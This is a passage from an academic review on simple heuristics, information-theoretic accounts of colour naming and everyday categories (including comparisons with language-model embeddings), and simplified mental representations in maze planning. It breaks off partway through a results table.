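where $R$ and $W$ count the pairs in which it points to the right and the wrong option. In Gigerenzer and Goldstein's data on the 83 largest German cities, the football cue separates 30% of the pairs, and the city with the team is the larger one in 87% of those. A person using take-the-best to compare two cities goes through these steps:

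1. If she has heard of only one of the cities, she chooses it. If she has heard of neither, she guesses.
2. If she has heard of both, she recalls what she knows about each city on the most valid cue.
3. If one city has the cue and the other doesn't, or she doesn't know whether it does, she stops and chooses the city that has it.
4. Otherwise she moves on to the next most valid cue. If she runs out of cues, she guesses.

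Here are four of the nine cues for three cities.

| Cue | Validity | Dortmund | Hannover | Essen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former exposition site | 0.91 | yes | yes | yes |
| Team in the top football league | 0.87 | yes | no | no |
| State capital | 0.77 | no | yes | no |
| One-letter licence plate code | 0.75 | no | yes | yes |

Someone comparing Dortmund with Hannover finds that both were exposition sites, moves on to football, and correctly chooses Dortmund as the larger city (it had 599,055 inhabitants and Hannover 513,010). The other two cues both favour Hannover, so someone who simply counted the cues for each city, which is called tallying, would have chosen Hannover. Weighting the cues by their validities would have given the same wrong answer, because 0.77 and 0.75 add up to more than 0.87. With Dortmund and Essen, the rule stops at football again and picks Dortmund, but Essen is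 larger. A person using the rule never reaches the licence plate cue, which favours Essen.

Take-the-best reduces what a person must retrieve more than what they must store. Each decision rests on one cue, but the cue differs from pair to pair, so a person who forgot the licence plates would have to guess whenever two cities matched on every other cue. Someone who decides by one good cue can therefore represent little else, as the first section suggested, only if that cue decides nearly every pair. The rule itself is still compact. There are $2^9 \times 9!$ ways to choose the directions and order of nine cues, about 186 million, so specifying one takes under 28 bits, compared with 72 bits for nine regression weights stored at 8 bits each.

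### Knowing less about the cities

Gigerenzer and Goldstein asked colleagues in statistics and economics for methods that should beat take-the-best, and compared them with it on all 3,403 pairs of cities. They simulated people who recognised some of the cities and knew some of the cue values. Across all these states of knowledge, take-the-best averaged 65.8% correct answers, the same as tallying weighted by validity, while multiple regression averaged 65.7%. Take-the-best looked up an average of 5.9 of the 20 available values, while the other methods used all 20.

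Two other linear rules scored only about 62%, because they sometimes chose a city the person had never heard of over one she knew. Their disadvantage disappeared when Gigerenzer and Goldstein made them choose the recognised city. Their lower scores therefore show the value of recognition, but are little evidence about whether combining cues helps.

Recognition also explains the first of two findings that go by the name "less-is-more effect". If a person recognises $n$ of $N$ cities, she recognises exactly one city in a fraction

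$$\frac{2n(N-n)}{N(N-1)}$$

of the pairs. The fraction peaks at about one half, when she knows half the cities. Suppose the recognised city is the larger one 80% of the time, which is roughly what Gigerenzer and Goldstein found with 26 students in Chicago. If she knows nothing else, she gets 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65% right. Someone who has heard of every city but knows nothing else about them can only guess, and gets 50%. In experiments, American students did slightly better on German cities than on American ones, and German students showed the reverse pattern. The effect requires recognition to be a better guide than whatever else people know, so we shouldn't expect it where fame and size are unrelated.

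### Twenty environments

The other less-is-more effect is more surprising because it involves ignoring cues that a person knows. The 1996 contest couldn't really test it, because the regression weights were fitted to the actual populations and no method had to predict anything about cities outside the data.

Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999) ran a harder test on 20 real data sets, including house prices, school dropout rates and how long mammals sleep. Each method learned from half of the objects in a data set and then compared pairs from the other half. The test also included the Minimalist, a version of take-the-best that tries the cues in random order.

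| Method | Cues used per decision | Correct when fitting | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fit the known cases best, but its score fell nine points on new ones, while the other methods lost four. The Minimalist's poor score suggests that looking at few cues isn't enough and that a good order matters. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, add that the simple rules did nearly as well as much more complex Bayesian methods. That result is impressive, but it also means that regression wasn't the strongest possible comparison.

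Take-the-best lost its lead over regression in a larger comparison. In 2015, Şimşek and Buckmann's *Learning From Small Samples* tested the methods on 63 data sets, with logistic regression as the standard statistical method. After training on half the objects, logistic regression got 74.7% of new cases right, decision trees 74.6%, take-the-best 74.3%, the single best cue 73.4% and tallying 72.5%. So take-the-best roughly matches good statistical methods when there is a fair amount of data. With very few training examples, tallying was generally the most accurate.

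### Why ignoring evidence can help

The usual explanation of these results is the trade-off between bias and variance. Suppose a learner estimates some quantity $f$ from a random sample $D$ and arrives at $\hat f_D$. Averaged over all the samples it might have met, its squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}_D\big[(\hat f_D - f)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}_D[\hat f_D] - f\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_D(\hat f_D).$$

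The first term is the squared bias, the error that remains after averaging over samples. The second is the variance, how much the estimate changes from one sample to another. A flexible method usually has low bias and high variance, because it can fit any real pattern but also fits the random noise in its sample. A rigid method has the opposite problem.

For example, suppose the true weight of a cue is 0.3, and a learner estimates it by averaging $n$ observations, each with noise of variance 1. The estimate has no bias and a variance of $1/n$. A learner who ignores the cue sets its weight to 0, which has no variance and a squared bias of 0.09. With ten observations, ignoring the cue gives a slightly lower expected squared error (0.09 against 0.10), even though the cue is informative and looking at it takes no effort. With a hundred observations, ignoring it is much worse (0.09 against 0.01).

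Take-the-best keeps variance down by judging each cue separately and using only the order of the validities. Multiple regression estimates each cue's weight while accounting for all the others. When two cues nearly always agree, their contributions are hard to separate in a small sample, so their estimated weights vary a lot from sample to sample.

Simple rules also start to work after very little experience. Şimşek and Buckmann calculated how often a learner decides correctly after inferring a cue's direction from a few examples. If the cue is right 80% of the time, the learner makes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of decisions correctly after one informative example and about 74% after three. The maximum is 80%.

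Take-the-best orders cues by validity alone, while a "greedy" method picks each next cue by how well it does on the pairs the earlier ones left undecided. The greedy order fits the German cities data better, at 75.6% against 74.2%. In 35 of the 63 data sets, however, the validity order predicted new cases better at some sample sizes and worse at none. In another 22, the choice of order made no difference. This supports the variance explanation, because both methods decide by one cue and differ only in how closely the order follows the training data.

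Take-the-best does best in environments where the lower-ranked cues can't change the answer or where the learner can't weigh them reliably. If the cues have weights 8, 4, 2 and 1, the last three together never outweigh the first, so the rule makes the same choices as the full weighted sum. Correlation between cues also helps it against regression, because the later cues add little to the first and the regression weights become unstable. With few examples, every weight is unreliable. By contrast, with three independent cues that are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78% of the time, compared with 70% for someone who stops at the first cue.

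### Heuristics as extreme priors

The single-weight example leaves out a third option, which is to use the cue but give it less weight than the data suggest. With ten observations, a learner who halves the estimate has a squared bias of 0.0225 and a variance of 0.025. The total error is 0.0475, about half that of either ignoring the cue or using the full estimate.

In 2018 Parpart, Jones and Love, in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, showed that much the same thing happens with whole decision rules. They started from ridge regression, which chooses the weights

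$$\hat w = \underset{w}{\arg\min}\; \lVert y - Xw \rVert^2 + \theta\,\lVert w \rVert^2,$$

where $X$ holds the cues, $y$ holds the outcomes and $\theta$ sets a penalty on large weights. This is equivalent to Bayesian inference with a prior belief that the weights are close to zero, and a larger $\theta$ means a stronger prior. Parpart and colleagues then assumed that the learner already knows each cue's direction. As the prior becomes infinitely strong, all the weights shrink towards zero but their ratios approach one. Only the ratios matter for choosing between two options, so the model ends up giving every cue an equal vote. In other words, it turns into tallying.

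Deriving take-the-best requires a different prior. The second model makes one prediction of the outcome per cue. Every cue can contribute to every prediction, but the prior penalises contributions from cues other than the prediction's own. With no penalty, each prediction is the same as in ordinary regression. An infinite penalty makes each prediction depend only on its own cue, with a weight that is a linear function of that cue's validity (essentially $2v - 1$). The model then chooses according to its strongest prediction. For Dortmund and Hannover, the exposition cue gives 0, football gives 0.74 for Dortmund, and the state capital and licence plate cues give 0.54 and 0.50 for Hannover. The strongest prediction comes from football, the most valid cue that separates the cities and therefore the one take-the-best would use.

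Parpart and colleagues ran this model on the same 20 data sets. With 10 or 20 training comparisons, the take-the-best end of the range beat ordinary regression on 18 of the data sets, which reproduced the less-is-more effect. But performance was usually best with priors of middling strength, which down-weight the correlations between cues without ignoring them. For tallying, a middling prior was best on all 20 data sets. Tallying lost to regression when both were given the directions of the cues in advance, so some of its earlier success had come from regression getting the directions wrong.

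Parpart and colleagues showed that regression loses to the heuristic because it gives too much weight to a small sample. Discarding information helps correct this, but a complex strategy with a suitable prior usually does better. This is strong evidence against one version of the less-is-more claim. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argued that where the effect occurs, minds would gain nothing from complex strategies even if those strategies took no extra effort.

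The result depends on having a suitable prior. Parpart and colleagues tried about twenty prior strengths and plotted the accuracy of each on the test cases, whereas a real learner would have to pick a strength without seeing those cases. This somewhat overstates how well the models with intermediate strengths would do in practice. But the best strength was roughly the same for small and large training sets, so a learner could perhaps carry it over from earlier experience. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020) followed this up by applying priors inspired by heuristics to practical data analysis, including brain imaging, and found that they worked well with both small and large amounts of data.

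### Networks that arrive at heuristics

Parpart and colleagues derived known heuristics from priors they had designed for the purpose. In *Heuristics from Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022) asked whether a learner would find the heuristics without such help. They trained recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from one trial to the next, on many short tasks of choosing between two options. Each task had its own cue weights, so a network couldn't memorise the answers and had to acquire a general way of learning from feedback, a process called meta-learning. The training also penalised the network's description length, the number of bits needed to specify its connection weights, which is why Binz and colleagues call the result *bounded* meta-learned inference.

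The strategy the networks learned depended on the environment. When the correct ranking of the cues was reliably known, they learned to decide by one cue, much as take-the-best does. When the directions of the cues were reliably known, they learned to weight the cues equally. When neither was known, they learned weighted combinations of several cues. Binz and colleagues tested these predictions in three experiments with people, whose strategies changed in the same way.

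Here a single objective explains both heuristics and also predicts when people will use each of them, which a list of heuristics can't do without further assumptions. It's interesting that the scarce resource was the length of the procedure. The networks received all the cue values at once, so ignoring some of them saved no search, although quick search was what Gigerenzer and Goldstein had stressed. The tasks were artificial, however, and the researchers chose what the networks could rely on knowing. (A later section covers networks trained on more realistic tasks.)

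### The quarrel over optimising

Gigerenzer has long objected to describing such rules as optimal under constraints. Optimizing in this way would require the mind to weigh the benefit of each further piece of information against the time and effort of getting it, and to stop when the time and effort outweighed the benefit. To decide whether to recall Hannover's licence plate, for instance, someone would need to know how likely it is to change her answer, how much a correct answer is worth and what else she could do with the time. Todd and Gigerenzer argue that this can take more knowledge and computation than unlimited rationality does, so the unrealistic assumptions "sneak in through the back door".

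Lieder and Griffiths can answer this, because they use optimality as a research tool for narrowing down the possible mechanisms and don't claim that people solve the optimisation problem in their heads. They also point out that psychologists have proposed so many heuristics that it's often hard to say which one people will use in a new situation.

So the first objection only works against a theory on which people optimise afresh at every decision. The networks of Binz and colleagues illustrate this, since the demanding optimisation happened during training and produced a rule that takes little computation to apply. Todd and Gigerenzer also complain that constrained optimisation sets an ideal that makes ordinary reasoning look flawed. That complaint has little force against bounded optimality, because it judges an agent against the best program the agent could actually run.

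Uncertainty is a more serious problem for the optimisers. A strategy is optimal only relative to a model of the environment, and it may do badly if the model is wrong. Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022), in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, give the example of games between strategic players. The textbook solution is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies that are best replies to one another. An equilibrium strategy is guaranteed to be a best reply only if the opponent also plays the equilibrium, which people rarely do in games they play once. Hertwig and colleagues add that, other things being equal, simple heuristics perform better relative to complex strategies as uncertainty grows. Lieder and Griffiths partly deal with uncertainty by averaging over possible environments, but someone still has to specify which environments are possible and how probable each one is.

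Heuristics face this difficulty too. If tallying and take-the-best amount to extremely strong priors, a person who uses them is also making assumptions about the environment, and no amount of data will change the assumptions that the prior fixes. These heuristics often do well on real data sets when examples are scarce, but that doesn't mean they will do well in an environment where the cues no longer predict the outcome.

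Proponents of ecological rationality have established that a simple rule can match or beat a standard method that uses more information, and have identified conditions under which this happens. Proponents of optimisation have shown that the simple rule is usually not the best use of that information if computation is unlimited, and that heuristics can themselves result from optimisation under a limit. Neither finding shows whether people discard the lower cues or just give them little weight. Parpart and colleagues leave this question open, noting that take-the-best may fit people's choices only because it resembles a more sophisticated strategy. If people stop at the first cue that separates the options, the cues below it will never change their answer, whereas if they give those cues little weight, their answer should sometimes change when enough of them point the other way.

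## Colour words and everyday categories as compressed meanings

A listener who hears the word "blue" can't recover from the word alone which of the many blues the speaker saw, whereas someone who uses take-the-best still knows the cues she ignored and can go back to them. A vocabulary is a lossy code shared by a whole community, so it's a good place to check whether people's abstractions are efficient. Two studies have done this with related measures of compression and reached opposite conclusions. One found that colour words in languages around the world come close to the theoretical limit of efficiency. The other found that people's everyday categories are less efficient than groupings derived from language models.

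### A colour vocabulary as a code

Some languages have only three or four main colour words, while English has about eleven. In *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (2018), Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues asked whether such different vocabularies could all be good solutions to the same problem.

In their model, a speaker sees a colour and wants to convey it. Her perception is imprecise, so what she has in mind is a distribution $m(u)$ over colours $u$, centred on the one she saw. She chooses a word $w$ with probability $q(w \mid m)$. The listener knows how she uses words, and he interprets $w$ as the average of all the meanings that could have led her to say it:

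$$\hat m_w(u) = \sum_m q(m \mid w)\, m(u).$$

The complexity of the vocabulary is $I(M;W)$, the number of bits that the word carries about the speaker's meaning. Its accuracy is $I(W;U)$, the number of bits that the word tells the listener about the colour. An efficient vocabulary minimises

$$I(M;W) - \beta\, I(W;U),$$

which is the information bottleneck with the colour as the variable of interest.

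For example, suppose there are four equally common colours: light red, dark red, light blue and dark blue. A speaker who sees one of them gives it a probability of 80% and gives the other shade of the same hue 20%.

| Vocabulary | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 |
| "Light" and "dark" | 1 | 0.28 |
| "Red" and "blue" | 1 | 1 |
| A word for each colour | 2 | 1.28 |

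"Red" and "blue" are more accurate than "light" and "dark" at the same complexity because they group the colours that the speaker confuses anyway. A separate word for each colour doubles the complexity but adds only 0.28 bits of accuracy, so it is better than "red" and "blue" only if $\beta$ is above 3.6.

The best vocabulary can also be fuzzy. When $\beta$ is 3.2, the speaker does best with four words, using the word for the other shade about 16% of the time. This code has a complexity of 1.37 bits and an accuracy of 1.13, and scores slightly better than either the two-word code or the sharp four-word code. Disagreement about what to call a colour can therefore be efficient. An earlier measure by Terry Regier, Charles Kemp and Paul Kay couldn't account for this, because it counted words instead of bits and so favoured sharp boundaries.

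### How close languages come to the limit

The evidence comes mainly from the World Color Survey, which covers 110 unwritten languages. According to *Methodology for using a Bayesian nonparametric model to uncover universal patterns*, an average of 24 speakers per language each named 330 colour chips, one at a time. Zaslavsky and colleagues added American English and left 15 languages out of the scoring because those languages had too few responses.

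They modelled the speaker's perception with CIELAB, a standard model of colour vision in which the distance between two nearby colours roughly matches how different they look. They also needed to know how often speakers want to talk about each colour. Nobody has measured this across these languages, so they estimated it from the naming data, averaging over languages. Because this is somewhat circular, they repeatedly made the estimate from four fifths of the languages and scored the remaining fifth.

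For each language, they found the value of $\beta$ at which its vocabulary came closest to the optimal one, and measured how far short it fell. They also compared the language's naming pattern with that of the optimal vocabulary, on a scale where 0 means identical.

| Assumed need to talk about each colour | Average shortfall (bits) | Average difference from the optimal vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
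| Estimated from naming data | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Equal for all colours | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| Based on the colours of objects in photographs | 0.24 | 0.40 |

The surveyed languages have complexities between about 0.8 and 2.7 bits, so a shortfall of 0.18 is small but not negligible. The shortfall also changes little with the assumption about need. The resemblance to the optimal vocabulary depends more on that assumption, because the average difference roughly doubles when the estimate of need doesn't come from naming data. The evidence that colour vocabularies are efficient is therefore stronger than the evidence that efficiency alone predicts their structure.

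To test whether any sensible vocabulary would have a low shortfall, Zaslavsky and colleagues shifted each language's categories around the colour circle. This gave 39 hypothetical variants per language with the same number of words and much the same pattern. In 93% of the languages, the real vocabulary was more efficient than every variant, and in the rest it was more efficient than most of them. The figure rose to 98% when they assumed equal need for all colours, so the result doesn't depend on estimating need from the names. The real categories are more efficient because they line up with the irregular shape of perceptual colour space. A second control used 1,800 artificial vocabularies with categories of random position and shape, and their average shortfall was 0.33 bits.

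The main result also holds with a different model of colour space, and *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning* replicated it with a new implementation.

Nearly all the fitted values of $\beta$ are just above 1, and their average is 1.03. Zaslavsky and colleagues conclude that languages give accuracy only slightly more weight than simplicity.

This number is a poor guide to speakers' priorities, though, because it depends heavily on how much imprecision in colour vision is built into the model. When Zaslavsky and colleagues used the greater imprecision assumed in earlier studies, the average rose to 1.77.

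As $\beta$ increases, the optimal vocabulary gains categories one at a time. This roughly matches the order Brent Berlin and Paul Kay proposed in 1969 for the history of colour terms, which starts with dark and light, then adds red, then green and yellow, then blue. Each new category begins as a minority usage. Agarabi, a language of Papua New Guinea, and Dyimini, from Ivory Coast, have similar colour vocabularies, but speakers of Dyimini agree on a word for blue much more than speakers of Agarabi do. The model places Agarabi slightly earlier in the sequence, at a stage where it predicts this kind of disagreement.

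The optimal sequence differs from real vocabularies mainly in when yellow appears. It starts with a yellow category, followed by black, white and red, whereas the simplest real vocabularies have black, white and red but no dominant yellow.

*Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) lists later applications of the method to pronoun systems, words like "this" and "that", and markers of tense. The method is harder to apply where meanings are exact. If each meaning picks out exactly one thing, a word carries as much information about the thing as about the speaker's meaning. Accuracy then equals complexity for every vocabulary, so all vocabularies lie on the theoretical limit. The measure can distinguish good vocabularies from bad ones only if the speaker's meanings are imprecise. Colour vision makes the meanings of colour words imprecise, but for words like "aunt" and "cousin"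 a theorist has to assume the imprecision, and *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) points out that it is unclear how to estimate it.

### Efficient vocabularies that nobody speaks

Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2024), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, showed that efficiency alone doesn't distinguish human colour vocabularies from artificial ones. They generated 800 artificial vocabularies by picking random colours as the centres of round, fuzzy categories. These vocabularies tended to be more efficient than the real languages, with a median shortfall of 0.09 bits. The 38% that didn't closely resemble any language in the survey were also more efficient than the real languages.

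This seems to contradict the 2018 study, where random artificial vocabularies did worse than real ones. The results probably differ because the two studies generated their random vocabularies differently. The 2018 study stretched each category at random and allowed up to 20 categories, while Carlsson and colleagues used round categories and kept only vocabularies in the human range of complexity. So whether real vocabularies do better than random ones depends on how the random ones are made. The shifted variants are a more informative control, since they preserve most of the original vocabulary.

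If many efficient vocabularies are unlike human ones, something else must explain why languages have the ones they do. Carlsson and colleagues looked for it in how people pass words on. They simulated a series of generations, each with two small neural networks, a speaker and a listener:

1. The new speaker learns from 300 examples of colours and names that the previous speaker produced. The new listener then learns by playing a game with the speaker.
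2. Both networks keep playing and learning. The speaker names a colour, the listener picks a colour in response, and both get a higher reward the closer the pick is to the original.
3. The speaker names a new sample of colours, which becomes the lesson for the next generation.

The first generation learned from random names. After up to 250 generations, the vocabularies had a median shortfall of 0.07 bits and resembled human vocabularies more than the random efficient ones did. They stayed within the human range of complexity even when the networks had 100 words available. When Carlsson and colleagues started the process from efficient vocabularies unlike any human one, the average difference from the nearest real language fell from 0.38 to 0.25.

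Learning and communication each worked less well alone than together. With learning but no communication, the vocabularies tended to be too simple, and about 6% ended up with a single word for all colours. With communication but no new generations, as in the earlier experiment in *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication*, the vocabularies were often more complex than any in the survey.

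The combined process also helps with the yellow problem. With three words, most runs ended in vocabularies like those of real languages with three colour words, and a smaller group ended near the theoretical optimum. Perhaps those languages have a good solution that is easier to reach than the best one.

These results bear on which resource is scarce. The training contained no penalty for complexity, so the vocabularies became simple because each generation had to learn the words from a limited sample. Limited experience also favoured simpler rules in the contests between take-the-best and regression. The complexity term in the bottleneck may therefore partly reflect how hard words are to learn across generations, and needn't measure effort or memory during a conversation. But ease of learning can't be the whole explanation, because Carlsson and colleagues found that networks learned vocabularies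 that cut the colour chart into vertical strips by hue as well as they learned human ones, although the strips were much less efficient.

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, point to a different source of simplicity, the need to communicate in discrete words. Their networks also reached efficient vocabularies through a colour game, and both the efficiency and the narrow range of complexity depended on this constraint. Carlsson and colleagues note that the resulting categories didn't always look human, which fits their own finding that many efficient alternatives exist.

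### Colour naming in language models

Large language models are trained to predict text, not to have efficient colour vocabularies. Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Culturally transmitted color categories in LLMs reflect a learning bias*, tested two of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, on versions of experiments that psychologists had run on people. In an English naming task, Gemini's answers closely matched those of native speakers.

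This could simply reflect the English in the model's training data, so a second experiment used made-up colour vocabularies that began as random assignments. In each round, a model generalised from examples in its prompt, and its answers supplied the examples for the next round. The vocabularies gradually became more efficient, as they do in chains of human learners. *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, the 2026 conference version, adds that only Gemini produced the wide range of complexities found in human languages. The other models moved towards very simple vocabularies, much as the small networks did when they learned without communicating.

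The models can't have copied the end result from their training text, because the words were new. But they may have learned from human text which colours tend to share a name, and applied that to the new words. The experiment therefore shows that the models favour efficient categories, but not whether they would do so without learning from people whose categories were already efficient.

Models that process images agree with people less consistently. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that the models agreed well with people on typical examples of colours but clearly diverged on a wider set. The models used 21 common colour terms between them, compared with the 11 basic categories of human studies, and gave the same colour different names on different objects. The study didn't measure efficiency. A measure based only on colour would treat the object's effect as noise, even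 where the object helps a listener work out what the speaker means.

### Everyday categories in people and models

Colour is unusually convenient to study because researchers agree fairly well on which colours look alike. There is no equivalent map of similarities for furniture or birds. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) studies everyday categories like these using three classic datasets from the 1970s, with 1,049 items in 34 categories. The data include ratings of how typical each item is of its category, such as an orange being a very typical fruit and a squash a less typical one.

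Shani and colleagues compared these categories with embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a network, from more than 40 models. The models ranged from small, old ones such as Word2Vec and BERT to versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen with up to 72 billion parameters. They took embeddings both from the input layer and from later layers, where the model had processed the word in a short sentence such as "This is a robin."

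To compare each model's groupings with human categories, the researchers sorted its embeddings with k-means, which divides points into a chosen number of groups while keeping the points close to the centre of their group. They used as many groups as there were human categories. They then measured how well the two groupings agreed using adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. The score averaged about 0.55 at the best layer of each model. BERT, with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times larger.

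Choosing the layer that agrees best with people somewhat inflates this figure. The figures for the input layer are also hard to reconcile. The main text gives an average of about 0.45, but the detailed results list 0.16 to 0.27 for BERT and less than 0.1 for most of the larger models. It seems safe to conclude that models recover human categories better than chance, but the size of the agreement is less certain.

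Shani and colleagues found only weak agreement between language models and people about how typical items are of their categories. They compared people's typicality ratings with how close each item's embedding was to that of its category name, and most correlations were below 0.2. Word2Vec did better, at 0.35 to 0.44, although its embeddings have only 300 dimensions, far fewer than those of the large models. So the loss of typicality doesn't seem to result simply from compressing meanings into fewer dimensions. The models could also represent typicality in a form that this comparison misses.

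### The claim that models compress more

The most striking claim concerns efficiency. Shani and colleagues scored each grouping $C$ of the items $X$ by

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta \cdot \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{c} \sum_{i \in c} \lVert e_i - \bar e_c \rVert^2,$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of item $i$, $\bar e_c$ is the centre of its group, and $\beta$ is 1. Lower scores are better. The first term is complexity, which for groups of sizes $|C_c|$ is

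$$I(X;C) = \log_2 |X| - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_c |C_c| \log_2 |C_c|.$$

For eight items in two groups of four, the complexity is $3 - (4 \times 2 + 4 \times 2)/8 = 1$ bit, since naming the group settles one of the three binary choices needed to identify an item. If one group has seven items and the other has one, the complexity is 0.54 bits. The second term, the spread of the groups, represents lost meaning.

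Every model's groupings scored better than the human categories. Shani and colleagues concluded that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories because these support flexible reasoning. Others have begun to repeat the claim. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) reports that human colour naming is near-optimal and, in the same passage, that language models compress more aggressively than people do.

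The problem is that the score measures spread in a model's embedding space. The human data contain lists and ratings but no coordinates, so the spread of the human category "bird" is the spread of the model's embeddings of birds. The competing groups come from k-means, which looks for the groups with the least spread in those same embeddings.

This nearly guarantees the result. The human categories are one possible way to divide the items into $K$ groups, so the best k-means solution with $K$ groups can't have more spread. Its complexity can't exceed $\log_2 K$, the complexity of $K$ equal-sized groups. If the human categories are equal in size, the k-means groups can't do worse on spread or complexity, even if the embeddings are random numbers.

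In practice, the human categories aren't exactly equal in size, and k-means doesn't always find the best solution. Shani and colleagues also tried other numbers of groups, for which the guarantee doesn't hold. But k-means still has the advantage of minimising one of the two terms. The sizes of the human categories, which determine their complexity, also depend on how many examples the original psychologists chose to list.

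For example, take eight animals, two for each combination of large or small and flying or flightless. Suppose that a model's embeddings put large and small animals 4 units apart, and flying and flightless ones 2 units apart. Grouping them by size leaves each animal 1 unit from the centre of its group, so the score is 1 + 1 = 2. Grouping them by flight leaves each animal 2 units from the centre, so the score is 1 + 4 = 5. People who sort animals by flight therefore look inefficient, but they would get the better score if the two distances were swapped, even though their categories would be the same.

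The score also adds bits to squared distances, which have no natural unit. Doubling every number in an embedding quadruples the spread but leaves the complexity unchanged. Unless the embeddings are on a common scale, two models' scores may differ only because one model's embeddings contain larger numbers.

Saying that the *models* compress is also a problem, because each model gives robins and sparrows different embeddings. The researchers' k-means algorithm put them in one group and ignored the difference. The comparison mostly restates the finding that k-means groups don't fully match human categories, because wherever they differ, the human categories will usually have more spread in the model's space.

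Shani and colleagues also found no correlation between the score and performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning (−0.20 across 13 models). They took this to support their view that compression and ability are different things. With so few models, even a correlation of 0.5 wouldn't have been statistically significant, so the result is weak evidence either way.

### What the categories have to preserve

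The colour study also compares people with a theoretical limit that no language can beat, and it would be odd to conclude from this that people compress badly. The informative comparison was between real vocabularies and altered versions of them, all scored in a model of colour vision that researchers had built for other purposes. A similar test of everyday categories could swap items between human categories, keeping the category sizes the same, and score the original and altered versions in a space based on people's own judgements of similarity. That would at least show whether human categories score better than the altered versions.

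Shani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no outside variable to specify what the categories should preserve, so they used closeness within each group instead. The choice of what to preserve matters more than the formula. As with the two gamblers' ways of grouping die rolls, sorting the eight animals by flight or by size takes 1 bit either way, but sorting by flight helps someone predict whether an animal will fly away, and sorting by size helps them predict whether it will fit in a box.

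People use the category "bird" to predict many things, including what an animal eats, where it nests and what other people will say about it. Categories that serve all of these purposes moderately well could look wasteful when judged on only one. Shani and colleagues favour a similar explanation, which may well be right, but their score can't support it because it doesn't take any of these purposes into account. Testing the explanation would require measuring how often people make each kind of prediction and how much a mistake matters, then comparing human categories with alternatives of the same complexity.

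## Planning with a simplified picture of the task

Everyday categories are hard to score because nobody knows all the purposes they serve. Planning tasks are easier, since the experimenter sets the goal and can work out which details matter for reaching it, then check whether people represent those details and ignore the rest. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022) did this with mazes in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*.

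### Choosing what to represent

Most theories of planning assume that people have a complete representation of the task and save effort by considering only some of the possible actions. In Ho and colleagues' model, which they call value-guided construal, the planner also chooses which parts of the task to represent. A construal $c$ is the set of details she keeps, such as the fact that a certain obstacle will stop her. She works out the best plan $\pi_c$ for this simplified task and then carries it out in the real one. The value of the representation is

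$$\mathrm{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|,$$

where $U(\pi_c)$ is how well the plan does in the real task and $|c|$ is the number of details in the construal. This is the resource-rational objective with a count of details as the cost.

Take a maze with three routes to the goal, of 6, 8 and 12 steps, where each step costs one point. Obstacle A blocks the shortest route and obstacle B blocks the middle one. Obstacle C stands right beside the longest route but doesn't block it. If the planner leaves out an obstacle that is in her way, she walks into it and keeps pressing the same key. Ho and colleagues discount each later step by 1%, so an endless series of wasted steps adds up to about −100. (The table ignores the discount on the short routes.)

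| Obstacles represented | Route planned | Utility in the real maze | Value of the representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 steps | −100 (stuck at A) | −100 |
| A | 8 steps | −100 (stuck at B) | −101 |
| B | 6 steps | −100 (stuck at A) | −101 |
| A and B | 12 steps | −12 | −14 |
| A, B and C | 12 steps | −12 | −15 |

The planner also gets stuck with the other three combinations. Her best choice is to represent A and B, although she never goes near them, and to ignore C, although she walks right past it.

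The example also shows that such mazes are a good test of whether people pick out the relevant obstacles, but a weaker test of the stronger claim that people "optimally balance" complexity against utility. Leaving out obstacles never closes the true shortest route, so the planned route is never longer than that one. The planned route either works, and is then as short as possible, or runs into an omitted obstacle. Apart from ties between equally short plans, a simplification therefore can't lead to a slightly worse result, and the exact penalty for representing an obstacle hardly matters as long as it is small.

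### What people noticed in the mazes

Each maze was an 11 × 11 grid with a cross of walls in the middle and a new arrangement of obstacles. Ho and colleagues preregistered the experiments and analysed data from 825 people in the planning versions. In the first experiment, 161 people navigated twelve mazes with seven obstacles each. After each maze, they saw the obstacles highlighted one at a time and answered "How aware of the highlighted obstacle were you at any point?" on an eight-point scale.

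People's awareness might depend on what they passed while moving, so in a second version the obstacles disappeared after the first step. A third used four "critical" mazes, in which some obstacles affected the best plan but were far from the best path. Half of the participants in that version took a memory test in which they had to pick an obstacle's real position from two options. In two more experiments the obstacles were hidden from the start, and people revealed them one at a time by moving the mouse over them before setting off.

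The model predicted all of these measures. It still helped to predict people's answers after Ho and colleagues accounted for two control groups. One group looked at the same patterns for the same length of time while waiting for a red dot to appear. The other followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along an earlier participant's path, so they made the same moves without planning them.

Ho and colleagues also compared the model with ten other predictors, including two search methods from artificial intelligence and simple distances. They put all the applicable predictors into one statistical model, removed each in turn, and recorded how much the AIC rose. (The AIC is a measure of misfit that includes a penalty for extra parameters, so a bigger rise means a more useful predictor.)

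| Measure | Rise without value-guided construal | Rise without the strongest rival | Strongest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness, initial mazes | 499 | 1,080 | Distance from the path taken |
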